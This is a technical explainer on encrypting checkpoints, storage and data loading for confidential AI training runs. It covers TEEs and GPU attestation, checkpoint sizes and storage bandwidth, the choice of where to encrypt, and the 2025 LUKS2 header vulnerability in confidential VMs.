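# Encrypted checkpoints, storage and data loading for confidential training runs

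## What a confidential training run must store, and who might attack it

Confidential training means training an AI model on machines whose operator cannot read the model or the data. A company that rents processors from a cloud provider, or places its own in a data center abroad, can use it to protect its model from the operator's staff. The hardware protects memory while the program runs, but training also depends on storage. A large run lasts for weeks and machines fail during it, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains everything it would need to resume. Checkpoints have to leave the protected memory and training data has to enter it, and the operator often runs the disks as well as the processors.

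A model with 1 trillion parameters has a 14 TB checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter. If it trains on 1,024 host machines, each with eight GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), and the hosts save a checkpoint every 10 minutes, they write 144 checkpoints a day. That is about 2,000 TB of daily writes to storage that the model's owner does not trust.

### Protected memory and the storage outside it

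A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, or alter without detection. The processor encrypts that memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single process. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. It can use several terabytes of memory, according to *OTRO* (2026), a paper on confidential inference. AMD's technology for CVMs is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

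The CPU's protection does not cover the GPU's own memory, so NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the driver inside the CVM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared key at startup and encrypt what they send each other. Since the GPU cannot access the CVM's private memory, they exchange ciphertext through a bounce buffer, a region of memory that the untrusted host can also read. A newer standard, TDISP, brings the GPU directly into the TEE and makes the buffer unnecessary, but both the CPU and the GPU must support it.

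The model's owner can check that a remote machine is in this state through attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which hardware and software is running. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. The CVM first obtains a report of its measurements, which are hashes of the code it loaded at boot, and a separate signing enclave on the host signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. For the GPU, a verifier in the CVM sends a fresh random number, which the GPU returns in a signed report on its firmware and configuration. The verifier traces the signature back to a key embedded in the device, checks for revoked certificates, and compares each measurement with NVIDIA's reference values. In the container software that NVIDIA describes, a key broker releases the model's decryption key into protected memory only after the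 machine passes attestation.

Authenticated encryption, usually AES-GCM, hides data and detects any change to it. The writer encrypts the data with a secret key and a nonce, a number used only once under that key, and gets the ciphertext and a short tag. A reader with the same key recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ. Reusing a nonce under the same key exposes relations between the two plaintexts and can let an attacker forge tags.

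The last component is the storage. A parallel file system spreads files over many servers so that many hosts can read and write at once. Lustre and IBM's Storage Scale are two widely used examples. Typically, one group of servers stores file names, sizes and permissions, while another stores the contents. All of these servers are outside the TEE.

### What leaves protected memory

The encryption between CPU and GPU ends inside the CVM, so it does not protect files on disk. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the traffic on one machine and found that the GPU driver uses its own encrypted bounce buffers, whereas disk and network traffic goes through the Linux kernel's general bounce buffer. The kernel copies data into that buffer unchanged. A checkpoint that has left the GPU is therefore plaintext in the CVM's memory,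 and it reaches the host as plaintext unless software in the CVM encrypts it first.

The table lists what crosses this boundary during a run. The consequences in its last two columns are inferences from what each item contains.

| Item | What it contains | What a thief learns | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's learned parameters | The model itself | Degrade the model or plant a backdoor |
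| Optimizer state | Running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter | How to continue the training without a setback | Destabilize the run |
| Random-number state | The position of the generators that shuffle data and drive other random choices | The order of future choices | Skew them, or make the run impossible to reproduce |
| Data position | Which training examples the run has already used | Progress through the dataset | Repeat some data and skip the rest |
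| Metadata | Names and shapes of the parameter arrays, step count, settings | The architecture and part of the training recipe | Put the pieces back together wrongly |
| Debugging output | Logs, loss curves, sample outputs, crash dumps | Anything from the pace of progress to raw memory | Mislead the engineers |
| Training data (read in) | Text, images, code or private records | The data | Teach the model something its owner did not intend |

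Debugging output is easy to overlook because engineers produce it outside the checkpointing code and often send it to ordinary monitoring services. Crash dumps are the worst case because they can contain the memory that the TEE was protecting. Schambach and colleagues disable memory dumps in the CVM's kernel for this reason. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a separate development mode that turns them back on. Even with these protections, a training script can still print a batch of private text to a log file.

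The weights matter most. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the Substack author elsiejang1, calls them the core intellectual property of the leading AI laboratories and, increasingly, national security assets. A checkpoint contains all the weights, so a thief who can read one doesn't need to break into a running TEE. If each weight takes two bytes, 2 TB of the 14 TB checkpoint is enough to run the model, and the other 12 TB lets the thief continue training from the same point. A checkpoint from the last days of the run is close to the finished model, and a run that saves one every 10 minutes produces many of these. An attacker who can only copy encrypted checkpoints can store them for years and read them all if the key ever leaks.

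### The attacker

The attacker to plan for is anyone who operates the hosts or administers the storage, or who has taken over such a person's account. *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (Vitaly Kuznetsov, Red Hat, 2026) makes assumptions that fit a training run well. The attacker cannot see the CVM's memory or processor registers. It can read and write the storage for long periods, whether the machine is running or switched off, and may have had access to the storage before the machine first started. Between any two reads, the attacker can therefore copy, alter or delete any checkpoint file, swap one file for another, or restore last week's version.

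Schambach and colleagues add an attacker who is easy to overlook, the Kubernetes administrator. Many clusters use Kubernetes to start and manage programs across machines, and its administrator can normally open a command line inside a running CVM with root powers. Memory encryption does not prevent this. They address the problem by attesting the application as well as the CVM and giving keys only to the application. In a training run, the same administrator could read an encryption key stored in a file that every root user can read.

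That the attacker cannot read TEE memory is an assumption about the hardware, and the vendors limit it themselves. Nertney and Mandakolathur count software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a device listening on the connection between CPU and GPU, among the threats that confidential mode addresses. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks. Schambach and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their own threat model, meaning the inference of secrets from timing and similar traces. If the assumption fails on a single host, the attacker gets whatever keys that host was holding, and how many shards those keys open depends on how the designer divided them up. (A shard is the part of a checkpoint in one file.)

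Against this attacker, a checkpoint needs confidentiality, integrity and freshness. Confidentiality means nobody without the key learns the contents. Integrity means the run reads back what it wrote, complete and in the right place. Freshness means the run reads back the latest state written, not an older valid copy.

Authenticated encryption provides confidentiality and most of the integrity protection, but an attacker can still see the size of each file and when it is read or written. Someone who sees a 14 TB checkpoint and guesses that it stores 14 bytes per parameter can work out that the model has one trillion parameters. A burst of reads across the cluster shows that the run has just failed and restarted.

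Checking tags doesn't ensure freshness, because an old checkpoint's tags are still valid. On the link between CPU and GPU, both ends count messages and use the count as the nonce, so a message that an attacker resends no longer matches the receiver's count and fails the check. Storage has no receiver that keeps such a count, since the machine that reads the checkpoint may be a replacement that has just started and has no record of earlier checkpoints.

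Encryption cannot guarantee availability, meaning that the data will be there when the run needs it, because it does not stop an administrator from deleting files. Schambach and colleagues leave denial of service out of their threat model because whoever controls the infrastructure can trivially cause it, and Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise leave out a host that cuts a tenant's network or power. Encryption does let the run detect a missing or damaged shard and stop instead of training on bad data, but surviving deletion requires a second copy held by a different operator. Encryption also adds a way to lose data, because a checkpoint is unreadable if its key is lost.

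### Why the training program must save its own state

On ordinary machines, other software can save a program's state, so the program needs no checkpointing code of its own. The host can live-migrate a whole virtual machine, moving it to another computer while it runs. For a single process, NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool copies the GPU state into host memory so that other software can write the process to disk.

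Neither method works for a GPU in confidential mode. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that cuda-checkpoint and the corresponding API both failed with the error "operation not supported". NVIDIA's staff confirmed the limitation and treated the question as a feature request. They said that live migration was also unsupported, and that it is delicate because a malicious operator could migrate the customer's data to its own machine. They added that NVIDIA was investigating the feature.

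There is no sign that this had changed by December 2026. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list new hardware and software components in version 1.1.0, the newer of the two releases they cover, but they don't list process checkpointing or live migration. A forum thread is weak evidence of a company's plans, but this one matches what users saw the software do.

Migration may still be possible despite the staff's objection, because a system could require the destination to pass attestation before the source sends it anything. But the state can't be left on an NVIDIA GPU and collected later, because the keys that protect GPU memory are temporary, and the hardware destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) warns that even unloading the driver destroys the keys the driver shares with the GPU, and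 that the GPU accepts a new secure session only after a reset that scrubs the GPU.

The training program must therefore copy the state it needs from the GPUs into the CVM's memory, encrypt it under a key that will remain available after the CVM is gone, and write the ciphertext to storage. For large runs this adds less work, because training frameworks already save checkpoints from within the program to leave out temporary buffers and to restart on a different number of GPUs. It is less convenient for the owner, because an operator that has to take a host down for maintenance cannot move the job elsewhere without interrupting the run, which then goes back to its last checkpoint. The danger that NVIDIA's staff described also remains in a milder form. An operator can still copy the encrypted files to its own machine, and whether that machine can read them depends entirely on the key broker's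 rule for releasing the key.

### Confidential hardware for many GPUs in late 2026

NVIDIA's first multi-GPU confidential mode, for Hopper machines, assigns all eight GPUs of a host to one CVM but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic. According to NVIDIA's release notes, which cover eight-GPU B300 machines from version 1.1.0, an owner who wants several GPUs in one CVM must assign it every GPU on the host. Each of the example's 1,024 hosts would then run one CVM, and each CVM would have to attest separately.

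NVIDIA announced a larger unit, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at the CES trade show in January 2026. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to extend confidential computing to a whole rack, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page presents it as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The example's 8,192 GPUs would still fill 114 such racks, so a run of that size has to connect many protected domains over a network and storage that are outside all of them. In confidential mode, current software does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that data moving between hosts must instead go from the GPU to the CPU, across to the other host's CPU, and then to that host's GPU.

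NVIDIA's newest offering, Confidential Bare Metal, is aimed at developers of frontier models. It launched on October 21, 2026, runs on dedicated servers at outside cloud companies, and lets the developer manage the software. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that NVIDIA extended confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and eight-GPU Rubin machines at the same time. The report describes protection for models and data in memory and during execution, so a checkpoint on the cloud company's file system would still need separate encryption.

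Published measurements lag well behind this hardware, and most of them concern inference, the running of a finished model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measures inference, and Schambach and colleagues tested their system by serving an 8-billion-parameter model from one H200 GPU. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of unprotected performance comes from *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a post about protecting models while they serve users. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, did train two models, of 41 and about 43 billion parameters, and found a slowdown of 10 to 13% in their main configurations. They used a single host with eight B200 GPUs, did not cover traffic between hosts, and timed training steps but not the saving of checkpoints. ITX, an earlier research design for confidential training,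 was built for the AI processors of the British company Graphcore rather than for NVIDIA's.

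## Sizing the load: how large checkpoints are and how fast they must be written

The size of a checkpoint depends almost entirely on the number of parameters and on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts them. Most large language models train with Adam or a close relative of it. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (which show how to change the parameter to reduce the error) and another of their squares. The GPUs usually compute with a short 2-byte copy of each weight, while the optimizer updates a more precise 4-byte copy. A checkpoint therefore stores, for each parameter:

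- 2 bytes for the weight that the GPUs compute with
- 4 bytes for the precise copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for the average of the gradients
- 4 bytes for the average of their squares

This comes to 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the example's 1 trillion parameters. Some engineers use 16 bytes, the amount training needs in GPU memory when gradients take another 2 bytes. A checkpoint can leave out the gradients because the next training step computes new ones. The random-number state, data position and metadata add very little.

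Adding GPUs doesn't make the checkpoint larger. In data-parallel training, groups of GPUs hold identical copies of the model and work on different data, and the run needs to save only one copy. With more hosts, each one can write a smaller share.

### The MLPerf Storage sizes

MLPerf Storage, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes a test that imitates the checkpoints of Meta's Llama 3 models at four model sizes. *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre*, by Wilson and De Salvador, lists the same checkpoint sizes for version 2.0 and for version 3.0, whose results came out in September 2026. The last column below divides each checkpoint size by the model's nominal number of parameters.

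| Nominal model | Processes that write it | Listed checkpoint size | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 | 105 GB | 13.1 |
| 70 billion | 64 | 912 GB | 13.0 |
| 405 billion | 512 | 5.29 TB | 13.1 |
| 1 trillion | 1,024 | 18 TB | 18.0 |

The first three fall short of 14 bytes because the benchmark counts in binary gigabytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones. For example, a sample run in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide *MLPerf Storage* saved the 8-billion-parameter model in 19.6 seconds at 5.34 GiB/s, which makes 105 GiB, or 14 bytes per parameter. In a post explaining the test, MLCommons attributes 90 of the 105 GB to the optimizer state, close to the 12 out of 14 bytes in the list above.

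The largest model has more parameters than its name suggests. MLCommons' *MLPerf Storage Benchmark Suite*, the documentation for version 3.0, lists 1,250 billion, so an 18 TB checkpoint works out to 14.4 bytes per parameter. MLCommons also reports the checkpoint size inconsistently, as 18 TB in its *Benchmark Suite Results* and 15 TB in its post. One published result suggests a figure in between, since a save that took 17.74 seconds at 877.52 GiB/s must have written about 16.7 TB. For planning, 14 bytes per parameter is more reliable than the benchmark's label.

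### Saving in two stages

Large runs save checkpoints in two stages so that the GPUs do not have to wait for all 14 TB to reach shared storage. First, the GPUs pause while each host copies its share of the state into its own memory or onto a local solid-state drive. In the second stage, called the drain, the GPUs resume training while each host sends its copy to shared storage.

The first stage is short because all hosts work at the same time, each on a small amount of data. In the example each host holds 13.7 GB, or 1.7 GB per GPU. On one node at Livermore with fast flash storage attached, the benchmark wrote at 5.5 GiB/s, which would take a little over two seconds for 13.7 GB. Even this pause can be worth removing. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) identifies the blocking copy from GPU to host as one of the main overheads of existing checkpointing software. The weights do not change during the forward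 pass, the part of a training step in which the model makes its predictions, so its software can copy them while the GPUs compute.

In a confidential run, the local drive is as exposed to the operator as shared storage is. If the first stage writes to the local drive, the CVM has to encrypt the data before writing it, and the drain can then send the same ciphertext to shared storage.

The local copy also reduces the load on shared storage, since a run can usually restart from it. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025), who works for the storage vendor VAST Data, cites a finding by Meta's Llama team that only 5% of failures disabled a whole host, and concludes that shared storage mainly has to cover those rare cases. This may be less true of a confidential run, because any fault that forces the operator to restart the CVM destroys any copy held in the CVM's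 memory, even if the host is healthy. Nobody appears to have published how often that happens.

### Lockwood's formula

The drain has to finish before the next checkpoint is ready, and it should finish well before that. Lockwood calls the time from one drain to the next the interval. The overlap is the fraction of the interval that the drain takes up. The time available for the drain is then the interval multiplied by the overlap, which gives the bandwidth:

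minimum write bandwidth = checkpoint size / (interval × overlap)

The run's owner decides the first two quantities, and the storage designer decides how much overlap to support. Training slows down only once the overlap passes 100%, when a new checkpoint arrives before the previous one has left the hosts.

In the 2026 talk *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, Lockwood looked for realistic values in the records of storage systems that VAST runs for its customers. He searched for bursts of writing that coincided with growth in the stored data, grouped bursts that came at regular intervals, and treated each unbroken chain of them as one training job. This produced 931 jobs on 22 clusters at four cloud providers, all with more than 1,024 GPUs. The models had between 36 billion and 1.3 trillion parameters.

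The median interval was 10 minutes and the median overlap 10.8%. Half the jobs had an overlap between 4.8% and 22.2%, and only 39 went above 50%. The number of GPUs explained only 2% of the variation in the interval, although Lockwood had expected cluster size to determine it because larger clusters fail more often. Model size explained 8%, and the cluster the job ran on was the best predictor, at 16%. Lockwood concludes that users choose their intervals more or less arbitrarily.

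The study covers only one vendor's customers, and only jobs that save on a regular schedule. Lockwood can't see what happens on the hosts, so he can't tell how long the GPUs paused in the first stage. He infers each model's size from the volume written, assuming 14 bytes per parameter, and in his 2025 study he put the error from this at about 15%. The median overlap depends on the speed of the storage these jobs used, and the same job on faster storage would have had a lower overlap. Lockwood sensibly uses the median as a starting point for a design, but it isn't evidence that a run needs a 10% overlap.

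His commercial interest is less of a concern because he argues that customers should buy less bandwidth. He compared two systems, each with 40.1 PB of capacity. The one with ten times the bandwidth drew 217 kW, while the other drew 26.4 kW, a difference that would power about 100 Blackwell GPUs.

### The running example

With a 14 TB checkpoint every 10 minutes and 10% overlap, the drain has 60 seconds, so the hosts together must write 233 GB/s. Each of the 1,024 hosts sends its 13.7 GB share at 0.23 GB/s, and encryption inside the CVM has to keep up with that rate.

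Lower bandwidth saves money but means restarting from an older checkpoint after some failures. If a host fails and its local copy is lost just before a drain finishes, the age of the newest complete checkpoint in shared storage is one checkpoint interval plus one drain time. The last column of this table shows that worst case.

| Overlap | Time to drain | Bandwidth, all hosts | Bandwidth per host | Training lost, at worst |
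|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 s | 467 GB/s | 0.46 GB/s | 10.5 min |
| 10% | 60 s | 233 GB/s | 0.23 GB/s | 11 min |
| 25% | 150 s | 93 GB/s | 0.09 GB/s | 12.5 min |
| 50% | 300 s | 47 GB/s | 0.05 GB/s | 15 min |
| 100% | 600 s | 23 GB/s | 0.02 GB/s | 20 min |

MLCommons reports that Meta had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or 7.8 a day. At that rate, the example run, with about half as many GPUs, might have roughly four a day. If only 5% of those destroy a local copy, the run falls back on shared storage about once every five days, and the overlap has little effect on how much training time is lost. If instead every failure restarts a CVM and wipes the copy in its memory, and the hosts keep no copy on a local drive, the run would lose about 24 minutes of training a day at 10% overlap and an hour at 100%. A confidential run that keeps its local copies only in memory therefore has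 more reason to pay for bandwidth than an ordinary run.

### What ByteDance's training jobs write

Lockwood observed training from the storage side. In *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used data from both the storage system and the training software at ByteDance. They collected traces of 30,000 training jobs over 90 days and studied five representative ones in detail, which together used 70% of the GPU hours. Each ran on roughly 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs and had a checkpoint of between 1 and 10 TB. They logged every operation on the storage system, HDFS, and matched the logs by timestamp with timings from the training software. This let them separate the time that storage took from the delay to the training job.

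The table gives averages per host. The time between saves is the number of steps between them multiplied by the average length of a step.

| Job | Saved per checkpoint | Time between saves | Time per save | Logits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text | 11.21 GB | 117 min | 56 s | off |
| Large text | 7.03 GB | 28 min | 26 s | 1.99 GB |
| Small multimodal | 1.40 GB | 64 min | 107 s | off |
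| Large multimodal | 5.84 GB | 61 min | 68 s | 0.18 GB |
| Multimodal "omni" | 13.93 GB | 48 min | 129 s | off |

Each host writes between about a tenth of the example's 13.7 GB and slightly more than that, and ByteDance saves far less often than every 10 minutes. The saves take 1 to 5% of the interval, toward the low end of Lockwood's range. The small multimodal job wrote the least data per host but still needed 107 seconds, so something other than data volume must have slowed it. A formula based only on size and bandwidth misses such delays, so a designer should leave some room for them.

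The last column matters more for confidentiality. Logits are the raw scores a model gives each possible output before it makes a prediction, and engineers save them to find out why a run is going wrong. In the large text job, each host saved 7 GB of checkpoint every 200 steps but 1.99 GB of logits at every step. The logits add up to 398 GB between checkpoints, 57 times the size of the checkpoint. They are also a constant load of 0.24 GB/s per host, slightly more than the example's hosts write during a drain. If all 1,024 hosts in the example saved logits at this rate, they would write about 21 PB of logits a day, along with 2 PB of checkpoints.

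Three of the five jobs had logit saving switched off, and Chen and colleagues say that developers mainly turn it on early in training, after a configuration change, or when a run starts to diverge. Saved logits still need the same encryption as the checkpoint, because someone who collected enough of them, together with the matching text, could train another model to imitate the first. If the owner sizes the encryption for checkpoints alone, it might not keep up when someone turns on debugging.

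Checkpoints also get copied for testing. ByteDance tests its models during training, typically every thousand steps and often in another data center with older GPUs. One such test of the large multimodal model read 2.6 TB of checkpoint data from the training site. The software then dropped the optimizer state and wrote 3.2 TB of converted model files at the test site, in two rounds. In a confidential run, those files would also need encryption, and the test machines would need access to the key.

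### What storage systems deliver

The MLPerf Storage results of September 2026 show whether 233 GB/s is a demanding rate. The checkpointing test uses no GPUs. It builds a synthetic model state in ordinary memory, saves it ten times with the standard functions of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, and then loads it ten times. The slowest process determines the result, which is appropriate because a checkpoint is useless if any shard is missing.

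StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* lists the fastest systems. The table gives some of its figures in decimal gigabytes, along with two results that NVIDIA (2026) published for its open-source AIStore software. It also shows what each system would mean for the example.

| System | Write speed | Time to drain 14 TB | Overlap at a 10-minute interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everpure FlashBlade//EXA, 30 data nodes | 942 GB/s | 15 s | 2.5% |
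| Azure Managed Lustre, 128 clients | 690 GB/s | 20 s | 3.4% |
| YanRongTech F9000X, 8 clients | 337 GB/s | 42 s | 6.9% |
| NVIDIA AIStore, 12 storage nodes | 143 GB/s | 98 s | 16% |
| NVIDIA AIStore, 3 storage nodes | 36 GB/s | 388 s | 65% |

The three fastest would meet the 10% target, and one of them is a cloud service that anyone can rent. AIStore misses it with 12 nodes, but its speed grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, so about 20 should be enough. These results are for particular configurations and do not show each product's maximum speed. Nebius' *MLPerf® Storage v3.0 results*, for example, include a write speed of only 19.5 GiB/s, from a test of the 70-billion-parameter model with eight client machines.

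Vendors run these tests themselves and choose which results to submit. MLCommons audits the submissions, but StorageReview did not repeat any of the tests. StorageReview notes that VAST, WEKA and DDN, which supply many of the largest AI clusters, did not take part in this round.

For a confidential run, a bigger gap is that the published accounts omit whether encryption was on. NVIDIA and Nebius describe their hardware and software in some detail without mentioning it, and the *MLPerf™ Storage V2.0 Benchmark Validation Rules* of MLCommons, from the previous round, neither require encryption nor have a setting for it. It is safest to read the figures as the speed at which storage accepts data, whatever the data contain. Ciphertext that a CVM has already produced takes up almost the same space as the plaintext, so the storage should accept it about as fast, unless the system compresses data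 to gain speed, because ciphertext does not compress. The benchmark does not test whether the CVMs can produce ciphertext fast enough.

### The case for much faster storage

Many designers would consider 233 GB/s too low. NVIDIA's reference design for B200 clusters, as Lockwood quotes it, calls for 156 MB/s per GPU to train text models and 488 MB/s per GPU for models that process images. For the example's 8,192 GPUs, that is about 1.3 TB/s and 4 TB/s, or 5 to 17 times what the checkpoints need. The reasoning is that GPUs cost far more than storage, so storage should be able to supply data as fast as the GPUs can take it in.

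Lockwood objects that these figures describe how fast data must enter the GPU's memory, and that the data can come from a drive inside the host. In his records, jobs read mostly at the start, when they load their checkpoints, and 86% of jobs wrote more intensively than they read. The large text job in the ByteDance traces loaded only about 9 MB of training data per host at each step, which supports his point for text.

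MLCommons uses another method in its post and gets a high figure of about 3.6 TB/s for 100,000 GPUs. It assumes that training stops during each save and that these pauses can take up 5% of the time. It also assumes 20 checkpoints between expected failures, so that each failure loses little work. The system must therefore save a checkpoint every minute and a half and write it in under five seconds.

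Most of the difference between this and Lockwood's answer comes from the interval between checkpoints. At the example's 10-minute interval, a 5% limit on pauses allows 30 seconds per save, which requires writing at 467 GB/s, only twice Lockwood's figure. MLCommons' rule is looser than the example, requiring a checkpoint only every 18 minutes for a cluster of 8,192 GPUs with four failures a day. Each host therefore has to encrypt between 0.23 and 0.46 GB/s for checkpoints. Under NVIDIA's guideline for image models, it would have to decrypt almost 4 GB/s continuously.

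## Choosing where to encrypt: application, file system client, disk or storage server

In the example, each host's share of the checkpoint has to be encrypted at 0.23 to 0.46 GB/s. The encryption could run in the training program, the parallel file system's client software, the disk driver in the CVM's kernel, or the storage server. All four options leave ciphertext on the drives, but they differ in which software holds the key, and this determines what the operator can still see or change.

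### The path of one block

A 4,096-byte block of the checkpoint holds 2,048 weights at 2 bytes each and starts in GPU memory as plaintext. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the H100 doesn't encrypt this memory while it runs. Hardware access controls keep the host out of the memory, but they would not stop an attacker who opened the chip package and probed the memory inside.

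When the training program copies the block out, the block travels encrypted to the CVM, where the driver decrypts it into private memory. Software can then read it as plaintext.

The kernel copies network traffic into its own bounce buffer unchanged, so software in the CVM has to encrypt the block first. According to Gu and colleagues, the usual practice is LUKS for disks and TLS for network traffic. TLS only protects the connection between two machines, and the storage server at the other end has the session key and recovers the plaintext.

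| Where the block is | Its form | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind access controls | No key involved |
| Bounce buffer between GPU and CVM | Ciphertext | The GPU and its driver in the CVM |
| CVM memory | Plaintext to software in the CVM, ciphertext in the memory chips | The CPU |
| Bounce buffer to the network card | Plaintext, unless software in the CVM has encrypted it | The CVM, if it encrypts |
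| Network | The same, with TLS as an optional extra layer | For TLS, the CVM and the storage server |
| Storage server's memory | Plaintext, unless the CVM used a key the server lacks | The CVM, if it encrypts |
| Drives | The same, with the server's own encryption as an optional extra layer | For that layer, the operator's equipment |

The TDISP standard would remove the bounce buffers, but Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVM-Store* that few TDISP products are on sale yet and that the standard does not protect data at rest. So even with TDISP, the CVM has to encrypt the block in its own memory, under a key that the storage operator never receives.

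The next table compares the places where encryption could happen. For every row, we assume that the operator controls the storage and has no access to the CVM.

| What encrypts | Can the operator read the contents? | What else the operator sees | What the operator can change without causing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program, with authenticated encryption | No | File names, sizes, times of access | Can put back a complete old file |
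| Lustre client | No | Sizes, permissions, timestamps, extended attributes | Can corrupt contents or put back old ones |
| Storage Scale client | No | The same, and file names | The same |
| dm-crypt in the CVM | No | Which sectors the CVM reads and writes | Can corrupt contents or put back old 16-byte pieces |
| dm-crypt with dm-integrity | No | The same | Can put back old sectors |
| Storage server | Yes | Everything | Anything |

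### Encryption on the storage server

Storage Scale can encrypt data on the server as well as in the client. *IBM Storage Scale* (Gerrard, Bolinches and colleagues, 2024) describes servers with self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything written to them and lock when they lose power. At startup, the server fetches a master key from a separate key manager and unlocks the drives. The unlocked drives return plaintext, which the server sends across the network without encrypting it.

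Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen or discarded drive. It covers file names and attributes as well as contents, takes almost no processor time, and lets the administrator erase everything at once by replacing the keys. But it offers no protection from the administrator, who works on a server whose drives are already unlocked. The model's owner would gain little by running the key manager. The owner could refuse to release the key the next time the server starts, but the drives must stay unlocked for as long as the training run uses them.

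### Disk encryption inside the CVM

The Linux driver dm-crypt encrypts a whole disk from inside the CVM. The kernel treats a disk as a sequence of sectors, usually of 512 or 4,096 bytes. The driver encrypts each sector when it is written and decrypts it when it is read, so the file system and programs work unchanged. LUKS is the standard format for these disks. It begins with a header that lists the encryption settings and contains the volume key, which encrypts the data and is itself encrypted under a password or another key.

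File names and sizes are inside the encrypted area, so the operator sees only which sectors the CVM uses and when. Red Hat warns that this access pattern can still reveal information, because CVMs that start from the same public image have similar disk layouts, and an attacker with a copy of the image can guess where the important files are.

The default cipher is AES-XTS. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and XTS varies the result with the sector number and the position within the sector, so identical data in two places produces different ciphertext. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so it fits in the same sector. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption* (Brož, Patočka and Matyáš, 2018) explains that this leaves no room in the sector for an authentication tag. If the operator flips one bit of ciphertext, the driver decrypts the 16-byte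 block containing it to random values and returns them to the program without an error.

In a checkpoint, 16 bytes hold eight weights in bfloat16, a common 2-byte number format for training. About half of all bfloat16 bit patterns represent numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more, and the largest are above 10³⁸, while trained weights are mostly far below 1. The operator can't choose the new values, but a few of them could crash a run or spoil its results.

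Because AES-XTS also uses no randomness, the same data written to the same place under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. An operator who copies the disk before and after a write can therefore see which 16-byte blocks changed. In ordinary pretraining, nearly all the optimizer state changes between checkpoints, so the comparison reveals little. It would reveal more about a fine-tuning run that freezes most of the model's layers and repeatedly overwrites one checkpoint file in place, because the operator could see roughly how much of the model was changing.

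The dm-crypt driver computes the tags, and a second driver, dm-integrity, stores them in extra sectors it sets aside. Brož and colleagues calculate that 32 bytes of tag data per sector take up 0.78% of a disk with 4,096-byte sectors, or 5.88% with 512-byte sectors. A program that reads a modified sector then gets an error instead of garbage, according to *dm-integrity* in the Linux kernel documentation. To keep each sector and its tag consistent after a crash, dm-integrity can write both to a journal before copying them to their final places, but writing everything twice halves the write speed. Red Hat reports that the tool for setting up LUKS disks still labels authenticated encryption as experimental, and Linux distributions don't use it by default.

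Even with tags, the operator can replay old data by restoring a saved copy of a sector together with its tag. Brož and colleagues state that their design does not prevent this, and that no design can if it keeps all its information on the disk, because an attacker can restore the whole disk. Tags limit the operator to restoring whole sectors rather than any 16-byte piece, but the operator can still combine half of today's checkpoint with half of last week's.

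Brož and colleagues designed their system to protect against a thief or repair technician who occasionally gets hold of a disk. They say disk encryption alone is insufficient against a skilled attacker who fully controls the user's system. A cluster operator is closer to that attacker, except that the operator can't see into the CVM. Red Hat wrote in May 2026 that Linux had no good defense against replay. Sommer and colleagues list two research systems that add freshness to disk encryption, MlsDisk and Rollbaccine, but both need a trusted store or replicas elsewhere.

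### The LUKS2 disclosure of October 2025

Disk encryption also depends on the settings in the LUKS header, which the operator can edit like any other part of the disk. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs*, published by the security company Trail of Bits on October 30, 2025, lists eight confidential computing systems that relied on the header without authenticating it: Cosmian VM, Flashbots' tdx-init, Oasis ROFL, Edgeless Systems' Constellation, Dstack, Fortanix Salmiac, Secret Network and Confidential Containers. On these systems, someone with write access to the disk could read and change everything the CVM stored there.

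LUKS2, the current version of the format, records the choice of cipher in the header, where no key protects it. One permitted choice is a null cipher, which returns data unchanged. If the operator supplied a disk whose header selected this cipher, the CVM opened the disk normally and wrote its secrets to it in plaintext. GitHub's advisory *Constellation has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions* (2025) adds that the operator could also fill the disk with data it chose, which might compromise the software that read it. LUKS was meant for the disks of PCs and servers whose owners don't expect the machine itself to supply a forged disk.

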